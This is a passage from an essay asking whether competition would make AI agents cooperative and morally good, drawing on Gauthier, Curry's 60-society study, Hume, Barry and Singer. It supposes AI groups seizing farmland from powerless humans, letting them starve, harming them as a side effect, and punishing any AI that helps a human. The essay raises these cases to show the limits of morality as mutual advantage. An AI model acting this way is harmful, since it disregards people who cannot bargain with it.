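Loyalty and contracts both benefit Ann because Bob has something to offer. If he has nothing, *a* is zero, so staying with him is worth nothing to her however likely another round is, and the equilibrium condition fails. Humans have a further reason to be kind to people who cannot repay them, because others may be watching for signs of character. In another experiment that Hoffman and colleagues cite, people cooperated more with those who had helped a third party in the belief that nobody could return the favour. Kindness to a stranger is useful evidence of loyalty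 when nobody can see loyalty directly. Agents that could read Ann's mind would not need it. They could see that she was loyal to them and indifferent to everyone else, and would have no self-interested reason to object.

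## Whether cooperativeness is the same as moral goodness

Someone who is loyal to her partners and indifferent to everyone else can be an excellent cooperator. Some philosophers and scientists think there is nothing more to being good than cooperating well, because morality consists of ways of cooperating that benefit everyone who takes part. If they are right, competing AI agents would only have to become reliable cooperators to become morally good, even if they had nothing like human feelings.

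### Morality as a bargain

David Gauthier turned this idea into a full theory in *Morals by agreement*, first published in 1986. He starts with agents who care only about their own goals and tries to show that they still have reason to accept moral rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, the argument begins with the prisoner's dilemma, in which agents who always choose the best individual option lose the gains from cooperating. An agent does better if it becomes disposed to keep its agreements with others who have the same disposition. The program FairBot has roughly this disposition.

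The agents must also choose the terms. In a 2013 revision of the theory, Gauthier proposed working out the most that each party could gain from cooperation, and then the fraction of that maximum that each possible rule would give it. The parties should choose the rule under which the smallest fraction is as large as possible. Suppose Ann could gain at most 100 and Bob at most 60, and they have three rules to choose from:

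| Rule | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Ann's fraction of her maximum | Bob's fraction of his maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 90% | 17% |
| B | 60 | 30 | 60% | 50% |
| C | 40 | 45 | 40% | 75% |

They choose rule B because it gives everyone at least half of their maximum. Rule A produces the largest total but leaves Bob with a sixth of his.

Gauthier adds that nobody may enter the bargaining with gains they made by leaving others worse off. If Ann had robbed Bob beforehand, he might accept poor terms out of desperation, but he would break the agreement at the first opportunity.

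The result is impressive because honesty, promise-keeping and a kind of fairness follow from self-interest, with no assumption that anyone is kind. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would have reason to follow such rules.

### What sixty societies call good

Gauthier's agents are ideally rational, and real people may judge differently. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested Curry's theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They took seven kinds of cooperative behaviour from biology and game theory, and predicted that people in every society would consider all seven morally good.

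Their evidence came from a large archive of anthropologists' writings. They used a sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world. For each society, the archive had at least 1,200 pages of description, and at least one professional anthropologist had lived there for more than a year. Curry and colleagues found 3,460 paragraphs about ethics, norms and related subjects in 603 sources. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three discussed their disagreements until none remained. In the end, 761 paragraphs contained 962 moral judgements:

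| Behaviour | Judged good | Judged bad | Societies where the sources show it as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 0 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 0 | 72% |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 53% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 58% |
| Dividing a disputed resource | 17 | 0 | 15% |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 90% |

The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired people for stealing openly because it showed they were not afraid of others. But seven other paragraphs show the Chuuk approving of respect for property. A 2018 TVOL summary of the study concluded that morality is cooperative "always and everywhere".

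The coding rules account for part of this near-perfect score. Readers counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a positive judgement, and the researchers searched under headings such as "Mutual Aid", where praise for cooperation is easy to find. But the readers never disagreed about whether a judgement was positive or negative, so they probably didn't overlook many societies that condemned these behaviours. The figure for fairness is probably low because the definition was narrow. Many sources praised sharing in general, but the readers counted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute.

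In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objects that morality covers more than cooperation, since people also care about things like how others treat the dead. He adds that rats and dogs cooperate but presumably have no notion of right and wrong, so the need to cooperate can't by itself explain why morality exists. If he is right, a population of AIs could cooperate extremely well without any notion of right and wrong.

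### What people call good and what is good

Even a perfect survey would show only what people consider good. Curry and colleagues counted avenging a relative's death and siding with one's group in a dispute as cooperative behaviour. They also mention that societies differed in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. A slaveholding society that condemned the theft of slaves would therefore count as respecting property, but this would not make slavery good. Similarly, a million AIs all approving of a rule would not show that the rule was good.

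Cooperation can also serve bad ends. Companies that secretly fix prices are cooperating, and so are the soldiers of an invading army. Curry and colleagues answer this objection with the example of thieves who loyally help each other rob a bank. They argue that people condemn cooperation only when it gets in the way of some larger cooperation.

Two companies in a cartel might gain 2 each by fixing prices, while their customers lose 5 in total. The customers could pay the companies a total of 4.5 to stop, and everyone would be better off. On this view, the cartel is bad because it prevents an arrangement that would benefit all of them.

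The answer works because the customers have something to offer. Suppose instead that a group of AIs takes farmland from people whose work and goodwill are worth nothing to it. The people cannot resist, and they cannot pay the AIs to stop, because the AIs can take anything the people offer. Taking the land spoils no larger cooperation, so by this standard the AIs have done nothing wrong.

Biologists use "cooperation" in a thin sense that includes any help given at some sacrifice to the helper, so sparing the people could count as cooperation. Game theory explains why agents help when help tends to come back to them or to others who carry the trait, but it gives no general reason to expect help for those who can return nothing. If "cooperation" includes such help, calling it good is plausible, but selection may not produce it. Selection may well produce cooperation for mutual advantage, but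 that leaves out much of what people mean by goodness.

### Those with nothing to offer

David Hume described this problem in 1751, in a passage that Chopra quotes in *Dehumanization As Prerequisite For Moral Failure*. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind ever to resist. Hume concluded that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own things only with our permission. He thought we plainly stand in this relation to animals. Humans could one day stand in the same relation to AIs.

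Gauthier accepts a similar conclusion, placing animals and people born with severe disabilities outside a morality of mutual benefit, and his argument makes this hard to avoid. Suppose Ann and Bob can produce 90 together and Cara's help would add nothing. Anything Cara receives comes out of the 90, so Ann and Bob do better without her. If she could add 12, they would gain by including her on any terms that gave her less than 12. The ban on starting from stolen gains doesn't protect Cara when she can add nothing, because its purpose is to make partners willing to keep the agreement, and Ann and Bob don't need her as a partner.

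Weaker parties are at a disadvantage even when they have something to offer. Curry and colleagues explain fairness as dividing a disputed resource in proportion to each side's bargaining power, so the shares are equal only when both sides have equal power. Under that rule, an AI with 99 times a human's bargaining power would get 99% of the disputed resource. Deferring to the stronger side is also one of their seven cooperative behaviours.

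In *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), the philosopher Brian Barry rejects Hume's theory as an account of justice but finds it impressive as an account of when people actually restrain themselves. It explains why victorious armies enslaved the people they conquered, why European settlers nearly exterminated the native peoples of North America and Australia, and how humans have treated other animals. Read this way, Hume's passage predicts what the strong will do but gives no reason to think they would be right to do it.

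Defenders of morality as mutual advantage have proposed several ways to include the weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lawrence Becker's suggestion that people would agree to insure one another against disability. If there is a 1% chance of needing care that costs 1,000, a premium of 10 is a reasonable price. But someone who is already disabled is certain to need the care, so healthy people would pay less if they insured only each other. Such insurance would help humans among AIs even less, because an AI runs no risk of becoming a biological human.

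Andrew Cohen also proposes that one party can bargain for another's moral standing. For example, Bob may refuse to deal with Jane unless she agrees that his dog has moral standing of its own. A powerful AI that cared about humans could demand the same for them from other AIs, but the protection would depend on what that AI cared about. People have negotiated this way mainly for animals they like, so the result could be good for pet-like humans and bad for the rest.

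Norms can also protect the weak, because the threat of losing partners can sustain helping humans as well as any other custom that requires sacrifice. But the same threat can equally sustain a norm against helping them. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* similarly concludes that the philosophical theory of justice as mutual advantage can protect vulnerable people but does not guarantee their protection.

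Someone could accept Gauthier's definition and conclude that AIs who let helpless humans starve would do no wrong. That view is consistent, but it makes the prediction that competing AIs would become morally good much less reassuring. Many philosophers prefer to base morality on a different kind of agreement. In T. M. Scanlon's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with Gauthier's, we should treat people according to principles they could not reasonably reject. A person with nothing to offer can still reasonably reject a principle that allows others to let her starve.

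### The expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer grants that human concern evolved among relatives and partners, but argues that reasoning extends it further. A person who wants her group's support has to defend her actions with reasons the others could accept, so she can't just say "it benefits me". Giving such reasons teaches her to treat her own interests as no more important than theirs. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why her tribe's interests should count for more merely because it is her tribe. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because those who step on it cannot decide in advance how far it will take them.

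There is some evidence that people act morally without expecting anything in return. People give kidneys to strangers and money to families on other continents, who will never repay them. Barry knew several philosophers who became vegetarians after reading Singer's *Animal Liberation*. They were presumably persuaded by its argument, since the animals had nothing to offer them.

The treatment of farmed animals is the main evidence on the other side. People kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year, many of them after a life in close confinement. Barry points out that people can object to this without accepting Singer's principle of equal consideration, as long as they give animals' interests almost any weight. Suppose better housing for a hen would reduce her owner's customers' welfare by 1 unit and increase the hen's by 50. Any customer who gave the hen's interests more than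 a fiftieth of the weight of their own would choose the better housing.

Most people are not cruel to the animals they meet. Barry notes that people sympathize mainly with pets, and that most of the suffering people cause animals is a side effect of making money or publishing research, so a worker in a poultry shed need not be a sadist. He also says people are very good at inventing justifications for cruelty. AIs might likewise harm humans without hostility, as a side effect of pursuing something else, and have a justification for it.

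Reasoning does extend people's concern beyond their evolved sympathies, but slowly, and most people stop early. Both the effect and its limits matter for AIs. If concern for outsiders were only an inherited trait, even a small disadvantage would eventually remove it. Reasoning could keep bringing it back, because an agent without the trait might still be persuaded by the argument for caring about outsiders.

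A simple model shows how much this could help. Suppose concern for outsiders makes an AI multiply more slowly than indifferent ones by a fraction s per generation, and in each generation a fraction m of the indifferent AIs reason their way to the concern. If no AI reasons its way out of it, the share of AIs that have it settles at m/s, or at 100% if m is larger than s. If 0.5% of the indifferent AIs reason their way to the concern each generation, half of all AIs would have it when the disadvantage is 1%, but only 5% would when the disadvantage is 10%.

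But selection could also act on m. Some AIs would be harder to persuade than others, and those that found reasons to dismiss the argument would multiply faster, so over time the population could become very good at dismissing it. Singer's argument also begins with agents who need to justify themselves to one another. AIs that can read each other's code may not need to, since they can check what a partner will do without asking for its reasons.

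Human generosity survives selection partly because most generous people give up little that affects how many children they have. Generosity towards humans could likewise last among AIs if it took few resources, if competition were weak, or if the AIs agreed not to let it become a disadvantage.

### Carlsmith's list

Carlsmith lists things that people worry about losing to competition: consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak, the prevention of suffering, and adequate reflection on the good itself. He compares the loss to a demanding job that gives workers only as much holiday as they need to keep working. An economy might similarly allow consciousness only as far as work requires it, and use workers who can do without it.

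Carlsmith worries that strong selection for one quality tends to separate it from others that used to accompany it. How far they separate depends on how strongly they are correlated. Suppose goodness and competitiveness both follow a bell curve across possible agents, with a correlation of 0.5. If an agent is one in a million for competitiveness, about 4.75 standard deviations above average, its expected goodness would be about 2.4 standard deviations above average. That is much better than average, though far from the best. With a correlation of zero, its expected goodness would be average. A correlation among ordinary agents may also disappear among extreme ones, so it helps to ask what would connect each item to cooperation.

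Nothing in the theory of cooperation requires consciousness. FairBot, for example, is a few lines of code. The commenter on Millidge's talk who called a world of only corporations dead also saw no good reason to be confident that cooperating machines would include any with subjective experience. Carlsmith makes a similar point by imagining a market of unconscious agents, in which one trades to make as many staples as possible and another as many paperclips. The market serves them both very well because they have money, but nobody in this world is better off in a way that most people care about. If AIs are conscious, it will probably be because intelligence brings consciousness with it, and cooperation would have little to do with it.

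A drive to cooperate could work through pleasure, as friendship usually does in humans. It could equally work through fear of punishment or something like guilt, and selection would not favour one over another if they produced the same behaviour. Shulman's emulations would at least spend their short lives rested and interested in their work, because that is when people work best. But this links pleasure to productivity, and it would hold even for a worker who cooperated with nobody.

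Some people hope that whatever works well is beautiful, as a gazelle is. Carlsmith is doubtful, since missiles aren't especially beautiful and factories are only moderately so. Flowers may be the best example in favour of the hope. They evolved their colours and scents to attract animals that carry their pollen in exchange for food, whereas grasses, which rely on the wind, have dull flowers. Cooperation produced beauty in this case because plants had to advertise to partners that couldn't inspect them. Agents that could verify one another would have less reason to advertise.

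A team that rests one day in seven works about 14% less than a team that never rests, so however loyal its members are to each other, it will fall behind unless the rest makes it more productive. Competing shops can keep a day off if they all agree to close on the same day, but only if the agreement covers every rival that matters. Leisure therefore requires cooperation so broad that it would largely end the competition that was supposed to produce cooperation.

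Of the parts of moral goodness considered here, concern for the weak is the least connected to the cooperation that selection favors. It could come from a norm, from a powerful agent who happened to care about the weak, or from concern for others that spread beyond its original use. Competition would not reliably produce any of these.

**Prevention of suffering.** Reciprocity gives agents a reason not to hurt partners who can retaliate or leave. It does not protect anyone else, and an agent that gives no weight to a victim's suffering has no reason to prevent it, even when doing so would take almost no effort or resources. Punishment, which helps sustain cooperation, may also work by causing suffering.

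**Reflection on the good.** An agent that stops to ask whether its strategy is morally wrong may lose ground to one that never asks. Carlsmith counts this among the ways that good values could be a disadvantage. Singer suggests that agents who must explain themselves to others will do some reflecting, but reputation can discourage them from acting on their conclusions. In the imagined community of AIs that rated all humans as bad, the first AI to decide that this was a mistake would lose its partners if it helped a human.
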